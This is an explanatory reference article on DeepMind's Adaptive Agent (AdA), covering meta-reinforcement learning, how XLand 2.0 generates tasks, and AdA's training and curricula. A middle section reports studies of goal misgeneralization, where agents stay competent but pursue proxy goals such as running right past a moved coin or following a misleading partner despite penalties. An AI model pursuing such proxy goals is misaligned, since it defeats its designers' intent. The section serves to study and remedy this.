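# DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) and human-timescale adaptation in XLand 2.0

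## Meta-reinforcement learning and the problem of learned goals

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, is an artificial agent that plays games in simulated three-dimensional worlds and improves at an unfamiliar game within minutes. DeepMind described it in the January 2023 preprint *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, and Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) presented the work orally at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. AdA is a neural network whose internal numbers, called weights, stayed fixed after training, so it held what it learned about a new game only in memory. This raises the questions of how a network with fixed weights can keep learning and what goal it pursues as it does.

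The training method was reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and its surroundings return a number called the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is called its policy, and in a neural network the weights encode it. As the agent tries different actions, training adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. In DeepMind's worlds, a player earns reward at each moment in which its goal holds, and none otherwise.

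AdA observes only part of the world's state. It gets a first-person view, as a person would in a video game, so it can't see an object behind a wall. This is called partial observability, and it makes memory valuable even within a single attempt, because the right move may depend on something AdA saw twenty seconds earlier.

### Learning that happens in memory

Reinforcement learning is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that the best methods of the time needed tens of thousands of rounds to master one Atari game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed the gap to the network's lack of the prior knowledge that humans bring to a game. They proposed using slow training to produce a network that learns quickly, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) published the same idea that month in *Learning to reinforcement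 learn*. This approach is usually called meta-reinforcement learning.

The recipe uses a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives its observation, its last action and the reward from that action. It attempts the same task many times and keeps its internal state between attempts. The researchers clear the state only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward across all attempts at a task.

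Because the tasks differ, no fixed behaviour does well on all of them. To earn a high total reward, the network must use early rewards as evidence about which task it faces, then act on that evidence later. Training therefore favours weights that make the internal state keep track of what has worked. If the weights are then frozen, the network still improves within a new task because its state still changes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes this as an "implicit online learning algorithm" that training gives to the memory. The improvement itself is called in-context adaptation.

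A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, illustrates the mechanism. In the easiest version that Wang and colleagues used, one lever pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better lever varies randomly between machines, and the agent gets 100 pulls on each machine. An agent that cannot observe its rewards averages 0.5 per pull, or about 50 in total.

Suppose an agent with memory pulls the left lever and wins. A win is nine times likelier if the left lever is the good one, so the probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected reward from pulling it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after a second win it is 0.89. If the first pull had lost, the expected reward from the right lever would have been 0.82, even though the agent had never pulled it. Over 100 pulls, the agent's total reward comes close to 90. Its weights don't have to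 change, because a running record of wins and losses is enough. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance on every bandit, including the easiest.

The algorithms that emerge this way can be good. In a version where the two levers pay independently, Wang and colleagues trained a network for 20,000 rounds of 100 pulls, then tested it on new machines with the weights frozen. It beat two standard hand-designed strategies but fell short of a third, the Gittins index, which is provably optimal under certain conditions. Duan and colleagues' network matched the Gittins index on machines with five levers and 100 pulls (78.7 against 78.3) but lagged behind it with 50 levers and 500 pulls (438.9 against 463.7). Training the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index directly closed the gap, which showed that the network could implement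 the better algorithm but the slow outer training had failed to find it.

Memory of this kind can also support deliberate experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a machine with eleven levers, allowing it five pulls. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives only 0.55 on average, but the amount reveals which lever gives 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, which gives a total reward averaging 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the first ten in turn until one gives 5.

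The network's learned strategy is fitted to its training tasks. Agents trained on slot machines where good odds on one lever meant bad odds on the other did worse on machines with independent levers, because they had learned to rely on a link that no longer held.

### Trials and episodes

For AdA, one run of a task is a trial. It lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world goes back to its starting state, except that AdA may face a different way. An episode is a series of *k* trials of the same task. AdA keeps its memory from trial to trial and loses it when the episode ends. In training *k* ran from 1 to 6, and in testing it went as high as 13. (Anyone who turns to Duan and colleagues will find the two words the other way round: their "trial" is the whole series.)

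Bauer and colleagues measure generalisation by AdA's zero-shot score, which is its score in an episode of one trial. AdA has no earlier experience of the task, so this score depends on skills that training put into the weights and whatever AdA can work out in the few seconds available. For longer episodes they report only the score in the last trial, which leaves AdA free to explore in the earlier ones. The weights, the game and the world stay the same across trials, so a consistent rise in score from the first to the last must come from memory, and therefore shows adaptation. In one illustrative task, AdA scored 0 in its first trial, 13 in its second and 16 in its third.

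A high score alone would not show that AdA had adapted to a task, because the task may resemble one from training. Training on repeated trials could also have made AdA perform worse on first attempts. To check, the team trained a second agent in the same way but only on single trials, and AdA's zero-shot scores matched that agent's.

Some tasks cannot be solved by generalisation alone. Bauer and colleagues built four tasks that look identical at the first step, with the same world, the same objects and the same number of hidden production rules (rules that replace certain objects with others when a stated condition holds). The rules and solutions differ between the tasks, but no policy, however well trained, can identify its task at the first step.

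A rising score is good evidence that AdA used its experience to earn more reward. It doesn't show what AdA was aiming at, because different aims can earn the same reward.

### When a capable agent pursues the wrong goal

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

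This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Go right" was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn. The reward was correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same example to distinguish this problem from goal misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing.

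In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck, dies or moves about at random. Langosco and colleagues formalised the distinction by testing whether a path through an environment fits a goal-seeking agent better than an arbitrary policy with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For an agent like AdA, the judgement therefore has to rest on observed behaviour.

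*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. Under this definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing a certain task well, whether or not it has desires or its network stores a goal.

It can still be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent's behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the end wall" until Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the spot just before it. The two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. Counting coins is also a weak test of an agent's goal, because an agent can collect many coins without looking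 for them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.5% of the time and the standard trained agent did only 3.63% better, a margin that may reflect only skill at staying alive.

An agent with the wrong goal can do more harm the more competent it is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a world model and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the world model makes the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

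The case closest to AdA comes from Shah and colleagues, who studied another DeepMind agent in a 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert partner sometimes showed the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than it would have by moving randomly. The agent received its past rewards as input throughout, which is what makes in-context adaptation possible, but it did not use them to correct its course.

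### Varied tasks as a remedy

A proxy goal survives training only as long as it keeps earning reward. If the coin is moved in some of the levels, "go right" earns less. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more randomisation helped further. The extreme version of this approach is to vary the training tasks so widely that only the intended goal earns reward in all of them.

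The variety has to be of the right kind, because an agent can learn a proxy for the goal from anything that stays constant throughout training. CoinRun levels were already diverse, and the 2023 replication used 100,000 of them, generated by a program, but their diversity did not extend to the coin's position. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that could lie anywhere within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training and confirmed that it works in CoinRun, but they think the main difficulty is anticipating every feature that should vary.

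The share of training tasks that separate the proxy from the true goal also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks into those where pursuing the proxy perfectly also means pursuing the true goal perfectly, and those where it can fall short by more than some set amount. The second kind are distinguishing tasks, and α is their share of the training tasks. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy, and is otherwise flawless, loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with the proxy-pursuing agent and still be considered successful. With one distinguishing task in a thousand, pursuing the proxy lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, and adding more tasks in the same proportions does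 not change that bound.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training tasks by regret, the gap between what the agent earns on a task and the most it could have earned. An agent pursuing a proxy has high regret on tasks where the proxy earns much less than the intended goal would, so selecting for high regret makes the agent train on those tasks more often. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization if tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are available for training and the reward is correct on them. AdA's curriculum also selected tasks by estimated regret, though DeepMind's stated reason was faster learning. Whether the mixture of tasks and curriculum gave AdA the intended goals is a separate empirical question.

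### XLand 1.0, the predecessor

The variety came from XLand, a generator of 3D worlds and games that DeepMind introduced in 2021, also to develop more capable agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built goals from simple relations, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something, joined by "and" and "or". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent received its goal as an input, and the goal changed from task to task, so a fixed habit like "go right" would not work across many tasks. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks.

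The XLand 1.0 tests measured zero-shot play by scoring an agent on a two-minute attempt at an unseen task. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, though a single moment of reward was enough to count. The remaining tasks were impossible for humans too. To become good at a particular new task, the agent needed about half an hour of further training, which changed its weights. It could not have learned from results during play as a bandit player does, because Stooke and colleagues left the reward out of the agent's observations.

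AdA's designers gave the agent its reward as an input and let it repeat each task without resetting its memory. They also extended the task generator to create XLand 2.0, adding production rules that a task could hide from the agent. An XLand 1.0 agent started each task knowing how its world worked, though not what was out of sight or what the other players' goals were. In XLand 2.0, AdA often had to learn by trial and error which objects would combine and what they would produce.

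## How XLand 2.0 builds a task

When AdA plays alone, a task consists of a world and a game. The world is the terrain, the objects on it and the place where the player starts. The game is the player's goal and the production rules that apply. XLand 2.0 builds both at random from a small set of components, so two tasks can need different solutions even though the controls and physics stay the same.

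### Terrain and objects

XLand 2.0 reuses the terrain generator that Stooke and colleagues wrote for XLand 1.0. The program fills an empty rectangular grid with flat floor tiles at one of six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces. It picks a square, draws a tile for it at random, rules out any tiles that no longer fit in the surrounding squares, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of open floor becomes the playable area. The program also varies the lighting and the proportions of the tiles, and sometimes mirrors the layout to make the world symmetrical.

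Players can drop off a ledge but need a ramp to climb back up, so a careless step can put an object out of reach for the rest of a trial. Stooke and colleagues estimated that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrains, even when rotations and reflections count as the same terrain and at least half of the area must be fully accessible.

Objects come in four shapes (wall, cube, sphere and pyramid) and three colours (black, purple and yellow), which makes 12 kinds. A world can contain several objects of the same kind. The program computes a probability for each spot on the playable floor and uses these probabilities to draw an object's starting position. The probabilities can depend on the height and type of the floor, so some objects tend to start on high platforms, for example. Other objects start in clusters of the same shape or colour.

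### Goals and reward

A goal in XLand 2.0 is a single relation between two things, one of which may be the player. There are four relations:

- **Touching** holds when two things are in contact, to within a millimetre.
- **Near** holds when they are at most one metre apart, measured between their surfaces. (The player's body is 1.65 metres tall.)
- **Hold** applies only to a player and an object, and it holds while the player is carrying that object.
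- **See** has two meanings. A player sees an object that appears in its field of view. An object "sees" something when nothing blocks the straight line between their centres. A player with its back to a cube therefore doesn't see the cube, although the cube may "see" the player.

Any relation can also be negated, as in "the black sphere is not near the yellow cube". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists touching as new in XLand 2.0. The designers removed relations that refer to floors and no longer allowed "and" or "or" in a goal. Production rules partly make up for the loss of "and" and "or", because they can force the player to meet several conditions in order or offer several routes to the same result.

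At every step of every task, AdA receives its goal as six numbers, called the goal code. The first number indicates whether the goal is negated, and the second identifies the relation. The other four give the shape and colour of the first object, then of the second.

The player earns reward on every frame in which its goal holds, so reaching the goal sooner earns more. In a 40-second trial, a player that reaches its goal after 10 seconds and keeps it satisfied earns reward for 30 seconds, three times as much as a player that takes 30 seconds. The player gets no reward for partial progress. In the probe task Crafting Pyramid, it has to combine eight objects into four, then two, then one, and it earns nothing until it makes the last object.

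Some goals are met from the start. In the probe task Don't Act, the player earns reward immediately but can't earn any more if it touches or lifts one of the two objects in the world.

### Production rules

A production rule has a condition and a list of products. The condition takes the same form as a goal. As soon as the condition holds, its objects vanish and the products appear. In one example from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the condition is that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, and the products are a purple cube and a black cube.

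The list of products can be empty, in which case the rule destroys objects. If the condition involves the player, as in "the player holds a purple cube", only the object vanishes.

These few elements let the designers imitate many familiar situations. In Antimatter, a yellow sphere and a black sphere destroy each other on contact. In Transform to Transport, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The player solves this by turning one into something safe to carry, moving it, and turning it back. Other tasks imitate factory machines, football practice and the cooking game Overcooked.

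A rule can also make the goal unreachable. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, Brennan, Williams and colleagues give a simple example from OpenXLand, their open-source framework based on XLand 2.0. The agent earns reward when an orange sphere touches a blue pyramid, but the world starts without a blue pyramid. Bringing the orange sphere near a black cube creates one. If the agent instead brings the sphere near a grey pyramid, both objects disappear and the agent can no longer make the blue pyramid. In XLand 2.0, a dead end like this ruins only the current trial, and AdA can remember the mistake in the next.

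### Three ways of hiding a rule

AdA also receives a description of the production rules at every step, with room for up to 16 of them. XLand 2.0 can withhold parts of this description in three ways:

1. It can hide a whole rule. The player then knows that the rule exists, but not what triggers it or what it produces.
2. It can hide one kind of object wherever that kind appears in the rules. A numbered placeholder stands in for it, so the player can tell when two rules involve the same unknown object.
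3. It can hide the relation in a condition. The player knows which two objects matter, but not whether they have to touch, be near each other or meet some other condition.

The player can learn a good deal from the placeholders. In the probe task Wrong Pair Disappears, it has to hold a black cube, which does not exist at first. One rule creates the cube, and another destroys objects needed to make it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also describes an easier version that hides only the input objects. There the player can read that unknown objects 1 and 2 produce a black cube when they touch, and that unknown objects 3 and 2 vanish when they touch. Before moving, it knows that the first rule is useful, the second is a dead end, and the two share an object, but it still has to find out which objects these are. In the harder version, it knows only that there are two rules.

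The four look-alike probe tasks described earlier each have three hidden rules. In one, the player needs only a single rule, making the goal object by bringing together two objects of the same colour. Another requires all three rules. In a third, two of the rules are dead ends, so trying everything is a bad plan. The hardest requires the player to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, because the two destroy each other as soon as there is a clear line between them. The designers note that even human players find this interaction hard to notice.

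### Drawing a task at random

The designers wrote the probe tasks by hand, but a program generated the training tasks. For one player, it works in this order:

1. It draws a goal at random: a relation, possibly negated, and two objects.
2. It adds a chain of one to four production rules, which the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. Each length is equally likely.
3. It puts the objects needed for the first rule into the world, along with up to ten distractors, which are objects that appear neither in the chain nor in the goal.
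4. It adds dead-end rules. Their conditions involve distractors or objects that the player needs, and their products are always distractors.
5. It chooses at random one of the three ways of hiding and the parts of the rules to hide.

As an invented example, suppose the program draws the goal "the player holds a black pyramid" and a chain of two rules. The second rule must produce the black pyramid, and it does so when the player holds a yellow sphere. The first rule must therefore produce the yellow sphere, and it does so when a black cube touches a yellow pyramid.

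The world therefore starts with a black cube and a yellow pyramid. The program adds three distractors: a black sphere, a purple pyramid and a yellow cube. It also adds a dead-end rule, under which the yellow pyramid and the black sphere turn into a purple pyramid if they come within a metre of each other. Finally, it hides the yellow pyramid wherever it appears in the rules.

| Rule | In full | As the player receives it |
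|---|---|---|
| First in the chain | black cube touching yellow pyramid → yellow sphere | black cube touching unknown object 1 → yellow sphere |
| Second in the chain | player holds yellow sphere → black pyramid | player holds yellow sphere → black pyramid |
| Dead end | yellow pyramid near black sphere → purple pyramid | unknown object 1 near black sphere → purple pyramid |

A careful player can work out much of the solution in advance. It needs a yellow sphere, which it can only get by touching the black cube with the unknown object. That object must be the yellow pyramid or the yellow cube, since the rules name every other kind of object in the world. The player should also keep the unknown object away from the black sphere.

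Suppose each trial lasts 30 seconds. In the first, the player tries the yellow cube, and nothing happens. It then picks up the yellow pyramid but passes too close to the black sphere, and both vanish. It earns no reward, but it has identified the unknown object. In the second trial it takes a safer route, picks up the black pyramid after 20 seconds and earns reward for the remaining 10. In the third it goes straight to the right objects, finishes after 12 seconds and earns reward for 18.

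The training tasks include dead ends because an agent could otherwise solve many tasks by triggering every rule it could find, with little regard for what the rules produced. In a task with dead ends, triggering rules indiscriminately often destroys something the agent needs.

Every chain in the training tasks has one to four production rules. Some probe tasks test AdA on structures that the generator would not have produced. Crafting Pyramid needs a chain of seven rules, and five of the 30 single-player probe tasks have no production rules. To make a two-player task, the program takes a single-player task and replaces some references to the first player with references to the second.

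### At least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives an order-of-magnitude lower bound of 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. This counts combinations of goals and rules but not differences in terrain. It assumes 4 shapes, 3 colours, 7 relations (although the four relations and their negations would make 8), at most 5 production rules with up to 3 products each, 7 options for hiding and at most 20 objects.

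A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. With 12 kinds of object and 7 relations, a condition can take 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 forms, and three products can take 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728. One rule therefore has about 1.7 million possible forms, and five rules together have about 1.6 × 10³¹, not counting goals, hiding and starting objects.

This simple multiplication overcounts because it counts the same five rules in a different order as a new set and includes impossible conditions, such as a cube holding a sphere. The figure of 10⁴⁰ is best read as the number of task descriptions the designers could write, and it is a poor guide to how many different skills those tasks require.

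AdA trained on a tiny part of this space. The designers generated a fixed pool of tasks in advance, for efficiency and to reduce variance, and they used two sizes:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

The number of tasks is the number of worlds multiplied by the number of games, so a single game accounts for 50,000 of the tasks in the large pool. The larger pool led to better scores on unseen tasks.

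Even the large pool held far more tasks than AdA could train on. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps on that pool. Each time it was given a task, it played 30 trials of at least 75 steps each. It could therefore have trained on at most about 44 million tasks, less than 0.2% of the pool.

### A few hundred possible goals

DeepMind's figure of 10⁴⁰ does not separate goals from rules, so the count of goals below is an estimate made for this reference. It covers single-player games and assumes that all 12 kinds of object can appear in a goal and that a relation between two objects involves two different kinds. Goals with the same meaning count once, so "the cube is near the sphere" and "the sphere is near the cube" are one goal. A goal about seeing counts as two when it involves the player, because "the player sees the cube" and "the cube sees the player" can differ.

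Twelve kinds of object form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, which gives the following totals:

| Relation | Between player and object | Between two objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Near | 12 | 66 | 78 |
| Touching | 12 | 66 | 78 |
| See | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| All relations | 60 | 198 | 258 |

Each goal also has a negated form, so the total is 516. The total depends on the assumptions but stays in the hundreds. If a goal can relate two objects of the same kind, such as two yellow spheres, the total rises to 588. If walls cannot appear in goals, it falls to 306. Stooke and colleagues used similar conventions when they listed the 212 basic relations of XLand 1.0, counting symmetrical pairs once, leaving out pairs of the same kind and excluding one of the four shapes.

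The goal language of XLand 1.0 was much larger because a goal could combine several relations. Stooke and colleagues calculated that there were more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three alternatives, each joining three relations from a set of 200. XLand 2.0 cut the number of goals to a few hundred and put the complexity into the rules.

If the large pool's 500,000 games were spread evenly over 516 goals, each goal would appear in nearly 1,000 games with different rules. Almost all the variety in AdA's training therefore came from the rules and the worlds. A task could be new to AdA even if AdA had pursued its goal many times before, so success on new tasks is limited evidence about the goals it had learned.

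## How AdA was trained and what each part contributed

DeepMind trained AdA with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, a curriculum that chose which tasks to practise, and a smaller agent that acted as a teacher at the start. The single-player version of AdA has 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. The other version has 533 million weights and trained for 70 billion steps on an equal mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. About half of the weights in each version (169 million and 265 million) belong to its memory, a type of network called a Transformer. The model sizes below count only these Transformer weights unless marked as totals.

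### One step through the network

XLand runs at 30 frames a second, and AdA acts on every fourth frame. It therefore takes 7.5 steps a second, or 300 in a 40-second trial. At each step it receives the following inputs:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | First-person colour view, 72 × 96 pixels |
| Goal code | Six numbers for the negation, the relation and the two objects |
| Production rules | Up to 16 rules of 26 numbers each, with special values for hidden parts |
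| Hand | Whether AdA is holding an object, how far away the object is and how hard AdA is gripping it |
| Last action | Ten numbers |
| Last reward | The reward from the previous step |
| Trial clock | Time left in the trial, time until the last trial, length of the trials and number of trials left |

An image-processing network reduces the picture's 20,736 numbers to 256. Each of the six numbers in the goal code selects a learned list of eight numbers, and a small network compresses the resulting 48 numbers to 8. A similar encoder turns the rules into 256 numbers. Another network then merges all the inputs into a single list, which is all the memory receives from that step. In the single-player version, the list is 1,536 numbers long.

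The memory is a Transformer-XL, a Transformer adapted for long sequences. At each step it compares the new list with stored records of earlier steps and draws most heavily on those that match best, an operation called attention. It has six layers, and each layer stores its inputs from the last 300 steps. The records in the higher layers contain information from earlier steps, so in principle information can last for 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. That is four minutes, the length of the longest training episode (six trials of 40 seconds).

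Two small networks take the memory's output as input. One produces the value, an estimate of the reward still to come. The other produces the policy, a set of probabilities for the options in each of six groups of controls. AdA samples its action from these probabilities and receives the action and the resulting reward as inputs at the next step.

AdA receives both its goal code and its reward. Before it has earned any reward, it can identify its goal only from the goal code. It can then use the reward to check whether the goal is met at that moment, which helps it work out what a hidden rule does.

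The goal code and the reward also give AdA overlapping information. Once AdA has succeeded in one trial, it could succeed in the next by repeating what it did just before the reward arrived, without using the goal code at all. A high last-trial score could therefore come from either strategy. The two inputs never conflicted in training, because the reward always followed the goal in the code. The designers report no experiment that removed or altered either input, whereas Wang and colleagues did this with the reward in their bandit experiments.

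### Testing the memory

The designers tested how much the type of memory mattered by training three agents that were otherwise identical. Each had 76 million weights in total and trained for 50 billion steps on tasks from the large pool, without a teacher. Training used no-op filtering, the simpler of the two curricula described below.

The first agent had a GRU, a standard recurrent network with a single fixed-size state. The second had a GRU that could also use attention to look up 64 stored states, one from every eighth step. These covered 512 steps, or just over a minute. The third had the Transformer-XL.

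The Transformer-XL performed best, the GRU with attention recovered most of that performance, and the plain GRU failed to adapt. The GRU with attention also ran more slowly than a Transformer of the same size. Recurrent networks without attention had been good enough for slot-machine problems, but in XLand the useful event may be one collision between two objects hundreds of steps earlier. Attention lets the agent retrieve that event directly.

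The designers trained only one agent for each design in these comparisons. To justify this, they separately trained the 76-million-weight AdA five times from different random starting weights. Across the five runs, the standard deviation was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile, which is the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks. The differences in the ablations (comparisons that remove or replace one part) were much larger. However, the designers checked only one design this way, and others may vary more between runs.

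### The learning rule

AdA learns with Muesli, an algorithm published in 2021 that trains the network to choose better actions and to predict a few steps ahead. Starting from the memory's output at step *t*, a small recurrent network predicts the reward, value and policy for that step and the next four. It does not predict the images.

Each prediction has a loss, a measure of error that training reduces:

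- **Reward loss:** Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)²
- **Value loss:** Σᵢ (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)²
- **Policy loss:** Σᵢ KL(π′ₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

Here *i* is the number of steps ahead, from 0 to 4, and Σᵢ sums the losses over all five steps. A hat marks a prediction made at step *t*. The reward loss compares the predicted reward r̂ᵢ with rₜ₊ᵢ, the reward AdA received *i* steps later.

The value loss compares the predicted value v̂ᵢ with a target, Gₜ₊ᵢ, which estimates the total reward from step *t* + *i* onwards. The target combines the rewards AdA received with the network's own predictions. The experience comes from a slightly older policy, and a method called Retrace corrects for this. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

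In the policy loss, π̂ᵢ is the predicted policy and π′ₜ₊ᵢ is an improved version of the current one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. If the target gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 when the network predicts 0.5 for each and 0.04 when it predicts 0.8 and 0.2.

Muesli makes the improved policy by raising the probability of actions with a high advantage, which are those expected to earn more reward than AdA's average action in the same situation. It first puts the advantages on a common scale and caps their size, so that a single surprising result cannot change the policy too much. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two equally likely actions with advantages of +1 and −1 would end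 up with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Another loss applies directly to the immediate choice of action. Muesli also keeps a slower-changing copy of the network, which it uses to choose actions and calculate targets.

None of these losses includes the goal code, so training encourages AdA to use the code only as far as that helps it predict or obtain reward.

The discount factor also affects how much exploration is worth. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full amount, and one 300 steps away for about 5%. Discounting continues across trial boundaries, so if trials last 40 seconds, a discovery at the start of the first trial that leads to reward only at the start of the second adds little to the total AdA learns to maximise.

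AdA makes little use of its trial clock. An agent that knows it has eight trials could use the first to explore, even if it scored lower there, but in tests AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether the episode had one trial or eight. The designers suggest that the discount, together with counting every trial's reward in training, may have discouraged giving up reward to explore. They also say that ignoring the clock could be the best policy for XLand 2.0.

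### No-op filtering

Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach AdA much, so the designers tried two ways of selecting better ones. The first, no-op filtering, extends a method that Stooke and colleagues used in XLand 1.0. AdA plays ten one-trial episodes of a candidate task, and so does a dummy player that never acts. The program then applies four tests, with all scores expressed as a fraction of the trial's length:

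1. The dummy's best score is no more than 1.1.
2. AdA scores 0.4 or more in at most five of its ten attempts.
3. AdA beats the dummy's best score by at least 0.01 at least once, or falls at least 0.01 below the dummy's worst score at least three times.
4. AdA's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.01.

Suppose a trial lasts 30 seconds and the dummy earns nothing. AdA earns nothing in eight of its ten attempts, but it satisfies the goal for 6 seconds in one attempt and 15 seconds in another, scoring 0.2 and 0.5. The task therefore passes every test. It would have failed the third and fourth tests if AdA had earned nothing in all ten attempts, and the second if AdA had scored 0.5 in six of them.

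The first test is meant to exclude tasks that the dummy does too well on, but its threshold seems too lenient to have any effect, because no score can exceed 1 if a player can earn at most one unit of reward per unit of time. Tasks whose goal already holds at the start can therefore get through if AdA often undoes the goal. The second half of the third test allows for this case.

AdA trains on each task that passes screening, then moves on to another. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives the training per task as 30 trials in the main text but 30 episodes in the appendix.

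### Prioritised level replay

The designers used the second curriculum, prioritised level replay (PLR), for both final versions of AdA. PLR keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks. Four times out of five, it draws a new task from the pool, and AdA plays the task without changing its weights. If the new task's score is higher than the lowest in the archive, PLR adds the task and, when the archive is full, removes the lowest-scoring one.

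The rest of the time, the program draws a task from the archive and AdA trains on it. The draw favours high-scoring tasks but also gives some weight to tasks that AdA has not played for a while, because their scores may be out of date. A task can be drawn repeatedly while it stays in the archive, unlike under no-op filtering. The designers tried archives of 10,000 and 50,000 tasks before settling on 1,000.

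The score comes from AdA's errors in predicting value. At each step, the program calculates the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

|r + γv′ − v|

Here r is the reward AdA receives on the step, v is its value estimate before the step, v′ is its estimate after the step, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose AdA expects 10 units of future reward, receives none on this step and then expects 12, perhaps because an object it needs has come into view. With γ = 0.99, the error is |0 + 0.99 × 12 − 10| = 1.88. The error is an absolute value, so outcomes better and worse than expected count equally.

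The program averages the errors over the steps in a trial so that longer trials do not score higher just because they have more steps. It uses only the last trial of each episode. Large errors are normal while AdA is still exploring, but in the last trial they suggest that AdA has not mastered the task even after a chance to adapt. DeepMind found that last-trial scores led to better results than first-trial scores or an average over all trials.

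Episodes with fewer trials tend to end with larger errors, so the program also adjusts each error for its trial number by subtracting the recent mean for that number and dividing by the recent standard deviation. In an invented example, a one-trial episode with an average error of 0.5 scores 1 if the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A six-trial episode with a last-trial error of 0.3, a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation scores 2, so that task takes priority although its error is smaller.

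The designers compared this score, the TD error, with two alternatives based on Muesli's look-ahead. One measured the difference between the value predicted for the next step and AdA's estimate on reaching it, and the other made the same comparison for the policy. They trained a 23-million-parameter agent with each score for 25 billion steps, without a teacher. The value-based alternative did worst. The policy-based one matched the TD error in episodes of 13 trials but led to lower zero-shot scores, so they kept the TD error.

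### Curricula compared

AdA did much better when trained with either curriculum than with tasks drawn uniformly at random, both on first attempts and after adaptation. PLR also beat no-op filtering, especially when AdA had many trials. One likely reason is that no-op filtering scores a task using single trials, which don't show whether AdA would master the task by the third or fourth. PLR scores the task after AdA has had time to adapt.

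Selecting tasks takes computing time because AdA has to play each candidate first. No-op filtering uses ten attempts per candidate, compared with one evaluation for PLR. For the same amount of computation, no-op filtering still did slightly better early in training, perhaps because its more thorough checks found better tasks, but PLR overtook it later.

Both methods selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones as AdA improved, for example tasks with more rules, even though neither method used complexity as a criterion.

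### Whether the scores measure regret

The designers describe PLR's score as an approximation of regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. *TRACED* (2025) explains that regret is approximated because nobody knows the optimal policy in complex environments.

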